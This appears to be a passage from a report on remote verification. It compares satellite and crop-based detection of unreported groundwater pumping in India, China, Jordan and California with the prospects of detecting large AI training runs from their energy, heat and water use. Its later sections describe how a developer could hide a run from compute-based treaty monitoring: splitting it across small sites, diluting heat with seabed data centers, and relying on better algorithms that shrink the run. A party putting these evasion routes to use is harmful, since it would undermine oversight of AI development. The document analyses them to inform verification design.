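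For 2005 to 2010, the new method gave a loss of 3.1 ± 0.1 cm a year, or 14 ± 0.4 km³. Water levels in wells gave 2.8 cm, or 12.3 km³. For August 2003 to October 2008, which is close to Rodell's period, the new method gave only 2.5 ± 0.1 cm.

| Estimate | Area | Period | Loss or deficit (km³ a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water ministry | Whole region | Probably 2004 | 13.2 |
| Satellites, Rodell's team | Whole region | August 2002 to October 2008 | 17.7 ± 4.5 |
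| Satellites, Long and colleagues | Whole region | August 2003 to October 2008 | About 11 |
| Satellites, Long and colleagues | Whole region | 2005 to 2010 | 14 ± 0.4 |
| Wells, Long and colleagues | Whole region | 2005 to 2010 | 12.3 |
| Central Ground Water Board | Punjab and Rajasthan only | March 2009 | 18.0 |

The error of ± 0.1 cm gives little reason for confidence, because it describes only how well a straight line fits the data after the analyst has chosen a method. Long and colleagues also ran three other standard methods on the same satellite data for 2003 to 2010, and the four results were 0.9, 1.9, 3.1 and 3.8 cm a year. They preferred 3.1 partly because it agreed with the well data. The well data are also uncertain, because converting a fall in water level into a volume requires an estimate of how much of the aquifer drains. Long and colleagues used about 15% for Punjab and Haryana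 and 10% for Rajasthan, and an error in these shares would change the well-based result in proportion.

The hydrological model overstated the loss by more than a factor of two, but this seems to have had little effect on the estimate. The model supplied only the pattern, and the same procedure without any pattern gave about 3.0 cm. On balance, the evidence favors Long and colleagues' view that Rodell's central figure was too high, though 3.1 cm lies just inside his range. The ministry's 13.2 km³ falls between Long and colleagues' well and satellite estimates for 2005 to 2010.

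The estimated rate of loss also depends on the years chosen. Groundwater in the region recovered somewhat from mid-2010 to the end of 2011, and Long and colleagues estimate a loss of only 2.1 cm a year when they use data through the end of 2012. About five years after his paper, Rodell told Dialogue Earth that he had updated the series and that the loss had continued at nearly the same rate. He thinks wet years average out over time.

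Rodell's latest work suggests that satellite studies more often err in the other direction. In *Spatially refined satellite gravimetry captures human signatures in global terrestrial water storage*, O'Neill, Rodell and Loomis (2026) fit a single trend directly to measurements of the distance between the satellites from April 2002 to November 2025, instead of making monthly maps and fitting a trend to those. Pooling so many years lets them resolve areas of about 12,000 km², compared with more than 120,000 km² for the usual maps.

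They identified 40 regions where human activity had probably contributed to a strong trend. The standard monthly products understated the trends in these regions by 33% on average, and by 52% in the seven regions smaller than 100,000 km². This is consistent with Long and colleagues, because standard products lose signal to smoothing, while Rodell's 2009 calculation overcorrected for that loss. The new method gives the trend in all stored water, not only groundwater, and a single rate for more than two decades, so it cannot show what happened to groundwater in India between 2002 and 2008, or whether a policy in the middle of the record made any difference.

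### North China

The Chinese gap is much larger than the Indian one. *Evaluation of groundwater depletion in North China* (Feng, 2013) covers Beijing, Tianjin, Hebei and Shanxi (about 370,000 km²) from 2003 to 2010. Subtracting simulated soil moisture from the satellites' total left a groundwater loss of 2.2 ± 0.3 cm a year, or 8.3 ± 1.1 km³. The official Groundwater Bulletin of China Northern Plains gave a loss of only about 2.5 km³ a year for the same period. The difference of 5.8 km³ is more than five times the stated error in the satellite estimate.

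The official figure could be accurate for what it covered and still leave out 70% of the region's loss, though an investigator who had only these two numbers might well suspect concealment. The bulletin's figure was for shallow aquifers in the plain. Feng attributes the difference to deep aquifers in the plain and to the piedmont, the strip of land at the foot of the mountains. The study area also includes Shanxi, which is mostly upland, whereas the bulletin dealt with the plains.

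Monitoring wells support the satellite total. They recorded a loss of 2.0 to 2.8 cm a year, which would be about 7 to 10 km³ over the whole area. The wells strengthen the satellite result because Feng subtracted no surface water, so a fall in reservoirs would have counted as groundwater loss in the satellite total but not in the well measurements. Chinese stations had been recording the falling levels, but the bulletin's total did not include all the water being lost.

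Nothing in Feng's comparison suggests that the government chose the scope of its report to leave out the worst news, though a gravity measurement cannot settle the question. AI reporting could easily produce a similar gap. A developer might report every model's original training but omit further training because the rules do not require it. An outside estimate of the company's computing would then far exceed its declarations, even though every declaration was true. Before treating a discrepancy as suspicious, a verifier has to establish that the two numbers cover the same activity.

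### Secret records on the Tigris and Euphrates

The Tigris-Euphrates region is the case where governments did withhold data. Voss and colleagues write that outsiders need each government's permission and cooperation to see the classified records.

Governments in the region regard water data as a matter of national security, according to Brett Walton of the news site Circle of Blue, who interviewed two of the researchers in 2013. James Famiglietti, who led the study, told him that "neighbors don't want each other to know how much water they're using". A state that published its pumping figures could give its neighbors an argument to use against it in disputes over the rivers. Turkey controls the headwaters and has built more than 20 dams on the two rivers, and others have accused it of withholding too much water from Syria and Iraq. During the drought that began in 2007, farms in southeastern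 Turkey did well on stored water while Iraq drilled wells.

The satellite figure of 91 km³ has little value as a test of self-reporting, because there was no report to compare it with. Long and colleagues checked satellite estimates against wells in India, but nobody could do that for this figure.

There was also no rule to enforce. Voss and colleagues point out that the countries have no formal allocation of rights to the rivers or the groundwater. Even if the satellites had been precise enough to assign each country a share of the loss, the result would have been grounds for complaint, not evidence of a violation. Voss told Walton that the team could not say what fraction of the region's water had gone, because governments either did not know the total or did not publish it.

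### Policy and pumping after 2009

The satellite findings can't have prompted the best-known Indian measure against overpumping, which came before they were published. *The Punjab Preservation of Subsoil Water Act, 2009* received the governor's assent on April 2, four months before the *Nature* paper. According to Singh, it began as an ordinance in 2008, on the initiative of the Punjab State Farmers Commission.

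The law bans farmers from sowing rice nurseries before May 10 and from transplanting the seedlings before June 10. It is meant to avoid the hottest weeks before the monsoon, when flooded fields lose the most water to evaporation and pumps have to replace it. It is hard to say whether the law worked.

| Period | Fall in Punjab's water table (cm a year) | Average yearly rainfall (cm) | Rice area (million hectares) |
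|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 to 2000 | 25 | 64 | 2.25 |
| 2000 to 2008 | 84 | 39 | 2.61 |
| 2008 to 2017 | 53 | 52 | 2.81 |

These figures come from Punjab Agricultural University, and a document from the National Green Tribunal, India's environmental court, reproduces them. The decline slowed by more than a third after the law, even though farmers planted more rice. But average rainfall was also a third higher, and the decline was slowest in the 1990s, when rain was plentiful and there was no such law.

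Sharma, Sidana and colleagues (2021), in *Role of public policy in sustaining groundwater*, used a difference-in-differences design, which compares changes in places a policy affects strongly with changes in places it affects little. They found that the water table kept falling after the law, and fell more in the districts that grow the most rice, where the law should have helped most.

The finding reached the national government. In November 2009, the water minister gave the Lok Sabha the satellite figures without disputing them (*Study on Ground Water Level*, 2009). He then listed what the government was doing, including projects to refill aquifers artificially, awareness programs and a model groundwater bill for the states to adopt. Much of this was old. The 2004 answer shows that the central government had first circulated the model bill in 1970 and sent it out again in 1992 and 1996.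 Water is a state matter in India, so the central government could only encourage the states to legislate.

The states acted slowly. Punjab, Haryana and Rajasthan are all missing from the list of states with groundwater laws in *Decline in Groundwater Levels* (2011). In August 2024, the government's answer to the upper house, Rajya Sabha's *Depletion of Groundwater Level in North India* (2024), counted 21 states and territories with such laws, including Punjab and Haryana. It also described a 60-billion-rupee program that pays states to encourage drip irrigation and crops that need less water. The program covers seven states, including Haryana and Rajasthan but not Punjab, which had the largest deficit. Neither the 2009 list nor the 2024 one presents any measure as a response to the satellite findings.

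Rodell blamed free electricity for much of the overpumping, since a farmer who pays nothing for power has little reason to switch off the pump. India's five-year plan for 2012 to 2017 called for separate farm power lines, so that suppliers could ration electricity to farms without cutting off homes. Dialogue Earth could not establish whether anyone was enforcing this.

The official figures show no general decline in pumping. India's groundwater extraction rose from 58% of recharge in 2004 to 63% in 2017, according to the national auditor's findings in Business Standard, and was 60% in 2024, according to official figures published by the Reserve Bank of India. Punjab's estimated pumping has fallen from 34.66 km³ in 2009 to 27.66 km³, but its estimated available groundwater has also fallen, to 17.63 km³, and the state still extracts 157% of that amount. Some of the apparent improvement may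 come from revised methods, as happened in Uttarakhand. Rajasthan's pumping has risen from 14.52 km³ to 17.05 km³.

The 2024 answer responded to a question about a study from the Indian Institute of Technology in Gandhinagar, which had reported a large loss of groundwater in northern India between 2002 and 2021. The ministry did not discuss the study. It compared well levels in November 2023 with their average over the previous twenty years and reported that water levels had risen in about 48% of the wells. The annex to the answer shows that levels had fallen in 51.5%. In Punjab they had fallen in 70% of the wells, and almost a quarter of the state's wells were more than 4 meters below their average.

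## Tracing unrecorded pumping to fields and wells

A gravity map can show that a region is losing groundwater, but not which wells or farmers are responsible or whether anyone broke a rule. Jordan covers 89,500 km², less than half the smallest area that GRACE can reliably measure. Researchers estimate that farms there pumped about 140 million m³ more groundwater in 2019 than the government had on record. Spread over the country, that water would be 1.6 mm deep, which is less than the yearly error in the Tigris-Euphrates estimate, even though that estimate covered a region eight times the size. The researchers detected the unrecorded pumping by studying crops in satellite images detailed enough to show individual fields.

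### From a green field to a volume of water

Most of Jordan is desert or close to it, so a field that is green in August is almost certainly irrigated. *Remote Sensing for Agricultural Water Management in Jordan* (Al-Bakri et al., 2022) used this fact to estimate how much water farmers had pumped. Imagery of data centers has no sign as clear as a green field.

They first mapped the irrigated land with images from the American Landsat 8 and European Sentinel-2 satellites. Leaves absorb red light and reflect near-infrared light, which gives a simple measure of greenness, the normalized difference vegetation index (NDVI):

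NDVI = (near-infrared − red) / (near-infrared + red)

In the arid Mafraq area, land counted as irrigated if its index rose above 0.30 between May and November. The maps were 81% accurate there and 94% accurate in the far southern desert.

The next step was to estimate evapotranspiration, the water that evaporates from the soil and escapes through the leaves:

evapotranspiration = crop coefficient × reference evapotranspiration

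The reference is the amount of water a standard field of alfalfa would lose in the same weather. The crop coefficient adjusts the reference for the actual crop and rises with greenness. The team used a model called SEBAL to find out how steeply it rises. The solar energy a field absorbs warms the soil, warms the air or evaporates water. SEBAL calculates the first two amounts and treats the remainder as evaporation, so crop water use is itself a residual. The team could then estimate the coefficient from greenness alone in places without hourly weather records. The results agreed closely with SEBAL's, but this tests only the shortcut, not SEBAL.

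Farmers apply more water than their crops use, because some leaks or drains away. At sample farms with known water deliveries, the crops used between 60% and 76% of the water. Dividing evapotranspiration by this share gives the irrigation volume.

In Azraq, in the eastern desert, reference evapotranspiration was 3,129 mm in 2018. A field with an average crop coefficient of 0.3 would use about 940 mm of water. Since crops in Azraq use 64% of the water applied, the farmer would have to apply about 1,470 mm. For a 10-hectare field, that is 147,000 m³, which an inspector can compare with the reading on the well's meter.

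### The shortfall in 2019

Al-Bakri and colleagues estimate that Jordan's farms used 702 million m³ of irrigation water in 2019. After allowing for canal water and treated wastewater, they attribute 375 million m³ to groundwater, about 60% more than the 235 million the Ministry of Water and Irrigation had recorded.

The assumption about leaks can't explain a gap this wide. If crops took up 60% to 76% of the 375 million m³, they used 225 to 285 million m³. The recorded 235 million m³ would have covered only the low end of that range, and only if almost no water was lost on the way to the crops.

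The results from Quwayrah-Disi, in the far south, are a better reason to trust the method. The ministry supervised the wells there, and the satellite estimate was close to the records, as it should be if the records are good. But this is one desert zone, and the result is weaker evidence that the method works in the highlands, where more rain falls.

Part of the gap seems to be unreported land. Jordan's Department of Statistics, which interviews a sample of farmers, put the irrigated area at 80,000 hectares in 2019. The satellite maps showed 98,000, and a separate mapping by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization showed about 107,000.

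An earlier study of three northern basins, *Geospatial Techniques for Improved Water Management in Jordan* (Al-Bakri, Shawash and colleagues, 2016), found nearly the same ratio, with 219 million m³ estimated by satellite against 138 million in the records. It has the same lead author and a similar method, so it adds little independent support.

### A check from below ground

Researchers can also check pumping records against water levels in wells. Gropius, Dahabiyeh and colleagues (2022), in *Estimation of unrecorded groundwater abstractions in Jordan through regional groundwater modelling*, built a computer model of the aquifers under Jordan and the southernmost part of Syria. The model divides the area into squares 2 km wide and nine layers of rock, and calculates how water moves between them as rain adds water and wells remove it. The team adjusted the properties of the rock in the model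 until it matched average water levels from before heavy pumping began. They then simulated 1960 to 2017 using the pumping recorded in the ministry's database.

The model matched the early decline in water levels, but from about 2010 levels in heavily farmed areas fell faster than recorded pumping could explain. The water level in one monitoring well dropped by about 30 m between 1988 and 2012, then by another 20 m in three years. The team then replaced the recorded irrigation of 256.9 million m³ a year with 448.5 million, which Al-Bakri had calculated from satellite images. This brought the simulated levels at this well and another much closer to the measured ones.

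The test is only partly independent, because the higher pumping figure comes from Al-Bakri's work and only the water levels come from elsewhere. The water levels support the conclusion that the records were too low but don't show by how much. The 448.5 million figure is the water the crops would need, all of it assumed to come from wells, and it is a fifth higher than the later estimate for 2019.

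Gropius and colleagues also had no data on pumping in Syria and set it to zero. But the first well taps the basalt aquifer, whose main recharge area is in Syria, so Syrian wells could have caused some of the fall that the model attributes to Jordanian farmers.

### From hotspots to wells

Jordan's water ministry began using satellites to look for violations in Ramtha, in the north of the country, between December 2013 and August 2014. Its surveys had shown 21,000 dunums of irrigated crops there (a dunum is a tenth of a hectare) and 12 million m³ of pumping. According to The Jordan Times' *Satellite remote sensing uncovers violations on underground water resources*, the satellite figures were 51,000 dunums and 36 million m³. The images also revealed crops that were illegal in the area, such as tomatoes and potatoes. The water minister said satellites had helped the ministry find another 500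 illegal wells across the country, but gave no breakdown of how inspectors had confirmed them.

Al-Bakri and colleagues later made the search more systematic by mapping crop water use and recorded pumping separately, then looking for places where crops used far more water than was recorded at nearby wells. They averaged water use over circles with a 5 km radius because highland farmers sell or carry water that far. They found 12 hotspots, which accounted for 127 million of the 140 million m³ missing in 2019. The ministry received the coordinates and used them to target its campaigns against unlicensed wells and illegal connections.

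The best-documented case is Hazeem, in the Azraq basin. USAID paid for the mapping there, and its report, *Remote Sensing for Crop Mapping and Assessment for Groundwater Abstraction During 2018* (2020), gives figures in millions of m³ from before and after the ministry's water authority intervened.

| Area | 2017: satellite | 2017: recorded | 2017: gap | 2018: satellite | 2018: recorded | 2018: gap |
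|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazeem | 6.5 | 1.7 | 4.8 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| East of the Azraq depression | 7.2 | 3.3 | 3.9 | 8.7 | 2.9 | 5.8 |
| Southeast of the depression | 3.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.2 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| Whole basin | 60.0 | 49.0 | 11.0 | 56.2 | 39.6 | 16.6 |

The evidence of unrecorded pumping was much stronger at Hazeem than for the basin as a whole. USAID assumed that crops used 60% of the water applied, which means Hazeem's crops took up about 3.9 million m³ in 2017. Recorded pumping was only 1.7 million m³, less than the crops took up, so no assumption about leaks can reconcile the two figures. For the whole basin in 2018, the gap would disappear if farmers lost 15% of their water instead of 40%. Losses that low seem unlikely in Azraq but are possible, and a farmer's lawyer would certainly raise them.

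The water authority shut 20 unlicensed wells at Hazeem and estimated that this saved 3 million m³. The satellite estimate fell by 4.7 million m³, and in February 2019 a team on the ground found abandoned fields. The closures probably do not account for the whole drop. Some farmers had replaced alfalfa with barley, which has a shorter season and needs less water, and some of the closures happened only in early 2019, after the drop.

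Despite enforcement at Hazeem, the unrecorded volume rose at one of the other two hotspots and stayed the same at the other. The basin's total gap between the satellite estimate and recorded pumping grew by half, mainly because recorded pumping fell by 9.4 million m³ while the satellite estimate fell by only 3.8 million. USAID concluded that the authority had lowered its estimates for farmers even though the irrigated area had grown. An analyst who looked only at the gap might have thought that theft had risen sharply.

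### Satellite measurement as the basis for penalties

Madera County, in California's Central Valley, uses satellite measurements to penalize individual growers. Madera County's *2026 Summary of Rules* (2026) sets out a yearly water budget for irrigated land, which shrinks until 2040, and penalties for exceeding it. A company called Hydrosat estimates evapotranspiration from satellite data and removes the part that rain supplied:

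evapotranspiration of applied water = total evapotranspiration − rainfall consumed

The county can then adjust the figure, for instance if the grower irrigated with river water.

Growers can choose a private meter instead if the county approves it. They must submit a map of the wells and fields, photographs, a calibration report every two years and a signed statement that the information is accurate. They must also report readings every month. If a meter breaks, the grower has ten business days to repair or replace it. The county assigns the satellite method to growers whose meters don't meet its standards, which makes it harder to gain from a broken meter.

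Growers did not accept the satellite figures easily. Madera County chose the method in 2020 and ran 2021 and 2022 as practice years without penalties, according to its *Land IQ Workshop* (2024). Even so, SJV Water's *Distrust of satellite monitoring delays Madera County's plan to penalize growers* (2022) reported that fear and confusion about the technology had delayed the penalties. Growers can now appeal their measured use, and the *2025 Summary of Rules* includes a procedure for appealing with a meter.

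The error for a single field matters more in Madera than in Jordan, because the county has to judge whether a grower is slightly over a limit. In *Digitizing Water Flow Data at the Pajaro Valley Water Management Agency*, an interview published by the meter manufacturer McCrometer, staff of another California water agency said satellite estimates were often off by 20% to 30%. The agency and the manufacturer both have an interest in meters, so this figure is closer to a pessimistic guess than a measurement. If it is right, a grower who used exactly the permitted amount could appear to be 25% over the limit.

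*A New, Rigorous Assessment of OpenET Accuracy for Supporting Satellite-Based Water Management*, from the Nevada research institute DRI, is more favorable. It found high accuracy on farmland, particularly for annual crops such as wheat and corn. However, it assessed OpenET, a public system that combines six models, rather than Hydrosat's product, and Madera mostly grows perennial crops. About 90% of the 11,800 acres in the county's own comparison of satellite estimates with flowmeters, *2022 Verification Project Results* (2023), was planted with grapes, pistachios or almonds.

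Field-level errors matter less over a region, as long as they are independent. If 25 fields each had an error of 25%, the error in their average would be 5%. Testing estimates for single fields requires reliable meter readings, and Thomas Ott, a DRI hydrologist, told Space War that detailed meter data are scarce.

Electricity records can be more accurate for a single pump. The California Energy Commission's *Decision Support Tool to Reduce Energy and Water Consumption in Agriculture* describes a method that uses a pump's smart meter data to estimate how much water it pumped. The method's error averaged 4% and stayed under 10% when checked against calibrated water meters at more than 20 pumps. But it works only for known pumps whose electricity data are available.

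### Gaps that are not theft

If a satellite estimate exceeds a meter reading, the farmer may have a hidden well, or the meter may be faulty. Al-Bakri and colleagues describe their hotspots as places with illegal pumping or incorrect metering, and Gropius and colleagues give both broken meters and illegal wells as reasons to distrust the records. Normal imprecision is too small to matter here. All six flowmeters that Cahn tested came within 5% of the average volume. But a jammed meter can miss any amount of water, and only someone who visits the well can tell whether the jam was accidental.

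Satellite images also don't show where a green field's water came from. Jordan's farms used about 327 million m³ from sources other than groundwater in 2019, mostly in the Jordan Valley, where a canal carries river water mixed with treated wastewater. If the estimate of that supply was 10% too low, 33 million m³ would be counted as pumped groundwater, almost a quarter of the national shortfall. In the highlands, where up to 600 mm of rain falls in a year, rain-fed plants can also be mistaken for irrigated ones. Al-Bakri and colleagues limit this problem by relying on images from the dry months, when rain-fed plants have turned brown.

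Other errors lead to underestimates of unrecorded pumping, because the method detects only water that reaches crops. In the less-farmed parts of the Azraq basin, recorded pumping in 2017 was higher than the satellite estimate, and USAID suspected that well owners were selling water to livestock herders. Sales to households are a much bigger omission. Tanker trucks supply Jordanian cities where the taps run for only part of the week, and El Said (2023), in *Jordan's 'black market' threatens its water security*, reports research that put these sales at 10.7 times the official figure. Because the satellite method misses this water, Jordan's unrecorded pumping is probably well above 140 million m³ a year.

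## What a training run gives off and why it cannot be weighed

Jordan's unrecorded pumping was too small for the gravity satellites to detect, so researchers measured the crops instead. A training run moves even less mass. A run of 10^26 operations, the size at which the three US state laws begin to apply, may evaporate about 200,000 m³ of cooling water, compared with the 140 million m³ unrecorded in Jordan. But a run also gives off heat, about as much as the electricity it uses.

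### From operations to heat

At 40% of their peak speed, 100,000 H100s need about 29 days for 10^26 operations, as the earlier table of thresholds showed. Real runs come close to 40%. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that when Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, each chip managed about 400 trillion useful operations a second, or 41% of its peak. Patel and Nishball (2024), in *100,000 H100 Clusters*, give 40% for very large runs in the 16-bit format.

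Interruptions would make the run somewhat longer than 29 days. Meta's cluster had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours, mostly from hardware faults. It was still doing useful training more than 90% of the time. At 90%, the run would take 32 days. It could take longer still, because a cluster with six times as many chips has more parts that can fail.

The power these chips use is less certain. Patel and Nishball count 700 watts for each H100 and another 575 for its share of the server's processors, network cards and power supplies. For a server with eight H100s, that comes to 10.2 kW, the manufacturer's rated maximum. But *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node* (2024) reports a median of 7.9 kW while such a server trained a Llama model, and a peak of 8.4 kW in a test meant to load it fully.

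The calculation below starts from the measured 7.9 kW. The allowance for other computing equipment comes from Patel and Nishball, and the allowance for cooling and power losses comes from Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI data centers.

| Step | Calculation | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Servers | 12,500 × 7.9 kW | 99 MW |
| Switches, storage and other computing equipment | add 10% | 109 MW |
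| Cooling, lighting and power losses | multiply by 1.2 to 1.4 | 130 to 152 MW |

Over 29 days, this is 91 to 106 GWh. The rest of this section uses 97 GWh, based on a power draw of 140 MW, near the middle of the range. Epoch AI's multipliers describe peak demand, so the true average power is probably a little lower.

Starting from the rated 10.2 kW would have raised the total by 29%, a typical error for this shortcut. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (2025) found that estimates based on rated power were off by 27% to 37% from the measured power of training, while a model fitted to measurements was off by 11.5%. Patel and Nishball's own total for 100,000 H100s is about 150 MW, but they start from rated power and leave out cooling, so it matches the top of the range here only by coincidence.

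At 7.8 cents a kilowatt-hour, the price Patel and Nishball use, the electricity for the run costs about $7.6 million. They estimate that the servers for such a cluster cost more than $4 billion. A developer who wanted to hide a run could therefore waste a lot of electricity, for instance by running chips slowly or in awkward places, without adding much to the total cost.

Nearly all of the 97 GWh becomes heat. The chips do no lasting mechanical work, and a finished model stores negligible energy. The energy in the air moved by the fans and in the light in the optical cables also turns into heat. The site therefore gives off heat about as fast as it draws power, roughly 140 MW day and night for a month.

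### Why gravity measurement fails

A satellite that measures gravity can detect only changes in mass, which a data center could cause in three ways. One is through the energy it uses. By Einstein's formula, 97 GWh has a mass of about 4 grams, and it leaves as heat as fast as it arrives as electricity.

Another is the building and its contents. If the whole site weighed a million metric tons, that would be one two-thousandth of the 2 billion tons that a 1 cm layer of water weighs over 200,000 km², the smallest area GRACE can reliably measure. The mass also arrives during construction, when no chip is running, and stays the same whether the chips are training a model or switched off, so even a more sensitive instrument right outside the fence could not use it to detect training.

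That leaves the cooling water. Some data centers cool themselves by evaporating water, which carries the heat away as vapor. Evaporating a liter takes about 0.67 kWh, so if evaporation removed all the heat, a site would lose about 1.5 liters for each kilowatt-hour. Operators also drain some water to stop minerals from building up. Two liters per kilowatt-hour is a generous allowance for both:

97 million kWh × 2 liters = 194 million liters = 194,000 m³ ≈ 0.0002 km³

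By the earlier calculation for Azraq, the run loses as much water as 13 hectares of desert crops need in a year. That is one ten-thousandth of the 2 km³ in a 1 cm layer of water over the smallest area GRACE can resolve. Even a 1 cm change is smaller than the error in a single monthly reading of the Tigris-Euphrates region.

A large site running for a whole year gives off more, but still too little to weigh. According to Epoch AI, the largest known AI data center is Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, with 1,037 MW of power for computing equipment. Such sites typically average 60% to 80% of capacity, so a steady 1 GW, including cooling, is about the most any existing site would use.

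| | Run of 10^26 operations | 1 GW site for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | 97 GWh | 8,760 GWh |
| Water lost at 2 liters per kWh | 0.0002 km³ | 0.018 km³ |
| Depth over 200,000 km² | 0.001 mm | 0.09 mm |
| Share of a 1 cm layer | 1/10,000 | about 1/110 |

Even the larger figure is an eighth of Jordan's missing groundwater. A longer record would reduce the satellites' error, as it did for aquifers. The Tigris-Euphrates trend had an error of 0.6 mm a year after seven years, about seven times the signal from the 1 GW site. If the error kept shrinking at the same rate, it would take about 25 years to fall to the size of the signal. This estimate assumes that the site draws all its water from an aquifer that nothing refills, and that the region has no wet or dry spells.

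Many sites would leave no such trace. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, the third largest on Epoch AI's list by power, uses air-cooled chillers, which release heat into the air with fans instead of evaporating water. Even for a site that does evaporate water, a perfect gravity measurement would show only a loss of water that an orchard could also have caused.

### How the signals differ

The size of the signal is only one reason gravity measurement suits groundwater. The table compares lost groundwater with the main things a data center gives off.

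| Property | Lost groundwater | Heat and electricity demand | Radio and magnetic emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the activity stops | Remains until recharge replaces the water | Ends within hours or days | Ends at once |
| Over time | Adds up for years | Adds up only in records, such as meter readings | Does not add up |
| If the user spreads the activity over many places | Same total, if all lie within one measured region | Each site looks smaller | Each site looks smaller |
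| With distance | Weakens, but satellites can still measure a region a few hundred km wide | Heat mixes into air or water | Weakens quickly |
| If the user tries to hide it | Nothing shields gravity | User can dilute or move the heat but not remove it | Metal enclosures block much of it |
| Other causes | Drought, shrinking lakes, drying soil | Any industry that uses much power | Other electrical equipment |

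The most important difference may be how long the evidence lasts. A satellite that passes over an aquifer in December still detects the loss of water that farmers pumped in June, but by then the heat from a training run that ended in June has dissipated. The only cumulative measure of the run is a record that someone keeps, such as an electricity meter reading, and the operator or its supplier may control that record.

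At the largest sites, a run can also be too short to stand out. Colossus 2, a SpaceXAI site in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.1 million H100s by Epoch AI's count. If its chips ran at the same share of peak speed as in the example above, the site could finish 10^26 operations in about two and a half days, or 0.7% of a year. Running the site at 80% of capacity for a year instead of 60% would add nearly 30 times that much computing.

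A farmer can't reduce the gravity signal by drilling more wells and pumping less from each, because the satellites measure the total loss across a region. But a training run is easier to hide when it is spread across sites. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider a run divided among 20 data centers with 5,000 H100s each. They expect this to become workable as methods for training across distant sites improve, and suggest that a government determined to break an agreement could easily afford it even if it cost 30% more. Each site would need about 6 MW, roughly what 5,500 American homes use, which they think is too little for power demand to be a useful way of finding secret sites.

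Heat can also be diluted at a single site, most easily in the sea. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, calculate how fast the water would have to move to hide a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents on the seabed. They assume 200 MW of heat, a cluster 100 m wide and mixing through 10 m of water. They allow the surface to warm by 0.3 °C, which is within its ordinary variation:

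200 MW ÷ (4.0 million joules per m³ per °C × 0.3 °C × 100 m × 10 m) ≈ 0.17 m/s

Coastal currents are usually well above this speed, so the warming would normally be indistinguishable from natural variation. In a sheltered lake or inlet, a similar calculation gives a rise of about 0.7 °C, or 2.4 °C in summer when the warm upper layer does not mix with the water below. Teague and colleagues still consider underground sites and ordinary industrial buildings more likely hiding places. They doubt that many developers would choose the seabed, because engineers need frequent access to repair a cluster.

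Water could also carry the sound of a cluster, but a hydrophone that picked it up would not identify a data center. The transformers would hum at 100 or 120 hertz, depending on the local grid, and the electrical equipment on ships, wind farms, pumping stations and offshore platforms hums at those frequencies too. A warm roof or a heavy load on the grid would not identify a data center either, because a factory could also produce them.

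Changes in an electrical load over time may be more informative than its size. Meta found that its chips sometimes raised or lowered their power use together, for example when all of them waited for a shared step to finish, which could change power demand by tens of megawatts in an instant. But detecting these swings requires measuring the power supply, which is much harder than looking at a site from above.

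Radio and magnetic emissions come from the electronics and might carry more detail about the computing, but they are hard to detect from a distance. The magnetic field of a compact device falls off with roughly the cube of the distance, so it is about a thousandth as strong at 100 m as at 10 m. Radio power falls more slowly, with the square of the distance, but a grounded metal enclosure blocks most of it. Slowly changing magnetic fields get through thin metal more easily.

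Heat and electricity do have two advantages over gravity. They appear as soon as the machines start, whereas the satellite maps come out weeks or months after the measurements. They also come from a particular building, so an inspector knows which site to visit.

### A shrinking signature

The 97 GWh in the worked example is based on a chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022. Newer sites get more computing from the same power. Colossus 2 has 946 MW for computing equipment, or about 850 watts per H100-equivalent, compared with the 1,400 watts implied by Patel and Nishball's figures for a cluster of actual H100s. At 850 watts, the run in the example would use about 59 GWh. Amazon's site in New Carlisle, which uses the company's own chips, needs about 1,270 watts per H100-equivalent, so the gain depends a good deal on the hardware.

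This comparison considers only the chips' peak speed. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training on Nvidia's B300 chips, which have more than twice the H100's peak speed in the 16-bit format. The run reached 21% of that peak at best and 18% on average, including restarts. Each chip therefore did 405 to 470 trillion useful operations a second, barely more than Meta got from each H100 two years earlier. A run at Colossus 2 that reached a similarly low share of peak speed would use at least as much energy as the original example.

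The number format also matters. According to Patel and Nishball, developers reached 35% of the H100's peak with 8-bit numbers. That peak is twice as high, so the run of 10^26 operations would finish in 17 days and use about 56 GWh. Someone who knew only a site's electricity use could therefore misjudge the number of operations by a factor of two or more. Converting well levels in India into volumes of water involved a similar uncertainty.

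Better algorithms probably shrink the signature faster than better chips do. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year took less than 10^26 operations to train, including some that set performance records (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026). The count includes post-training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. Most of those models therefore took smaller training runs than the example here.

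Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that outsiders had generally overestimated the computing used to train the company's Claude models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. Inferring computing from a model's capabilities is therefore a risky way to find unreported runs. An investigator who assumed that models this capable took more than 10^26 operations to train would have accused the company of runs it never carried out.

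Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the operations needed for a given capability fall by a factor of about three each year. For chips, they cite a yearly gain of 1.6 times in performance per watt. The sites that Epoch AI tracks suggest slower progress in practice, since going from 1,400 to 850 watts in two and a half years is a gain of only about 1.2 times a year. Combining that slower rate with the algorithmic one:

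97 GWh ÷ (3 × 1.2)² ≈ 7.5 GWh after two years

Spread over the same 29 days, this is about 11 MW. Scher and Thiergart quote a 2023 estimate of around 500 data centers above 10 MW worldwide. So within two years, a capability that now takes a 140 MW site might need only a facility of a common size. Two years may be too long, because the estimate of algorithmic progress dates from 2024 and McCandlish expects progress to speed up as AI systems take over more of the research.

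On LessWrong, backslashN called Anthropic's disclosure very bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring computing power. Some proposals assume that better algorithms can safely become public because every cluster large enough to exploit them would be monitored. If dangerous models need much less computing than the planners thought, small unmonitored clusters may be enough to train them. Vladimir Nesov replied that this depends on how much computing the dangerous capabilities require. Nesov guessed that the strongest released Claude models may have taken about 3 × 10^26 operations to train, and that the year's improvements in algorithms might cut that to 10^26, which is still a large run.

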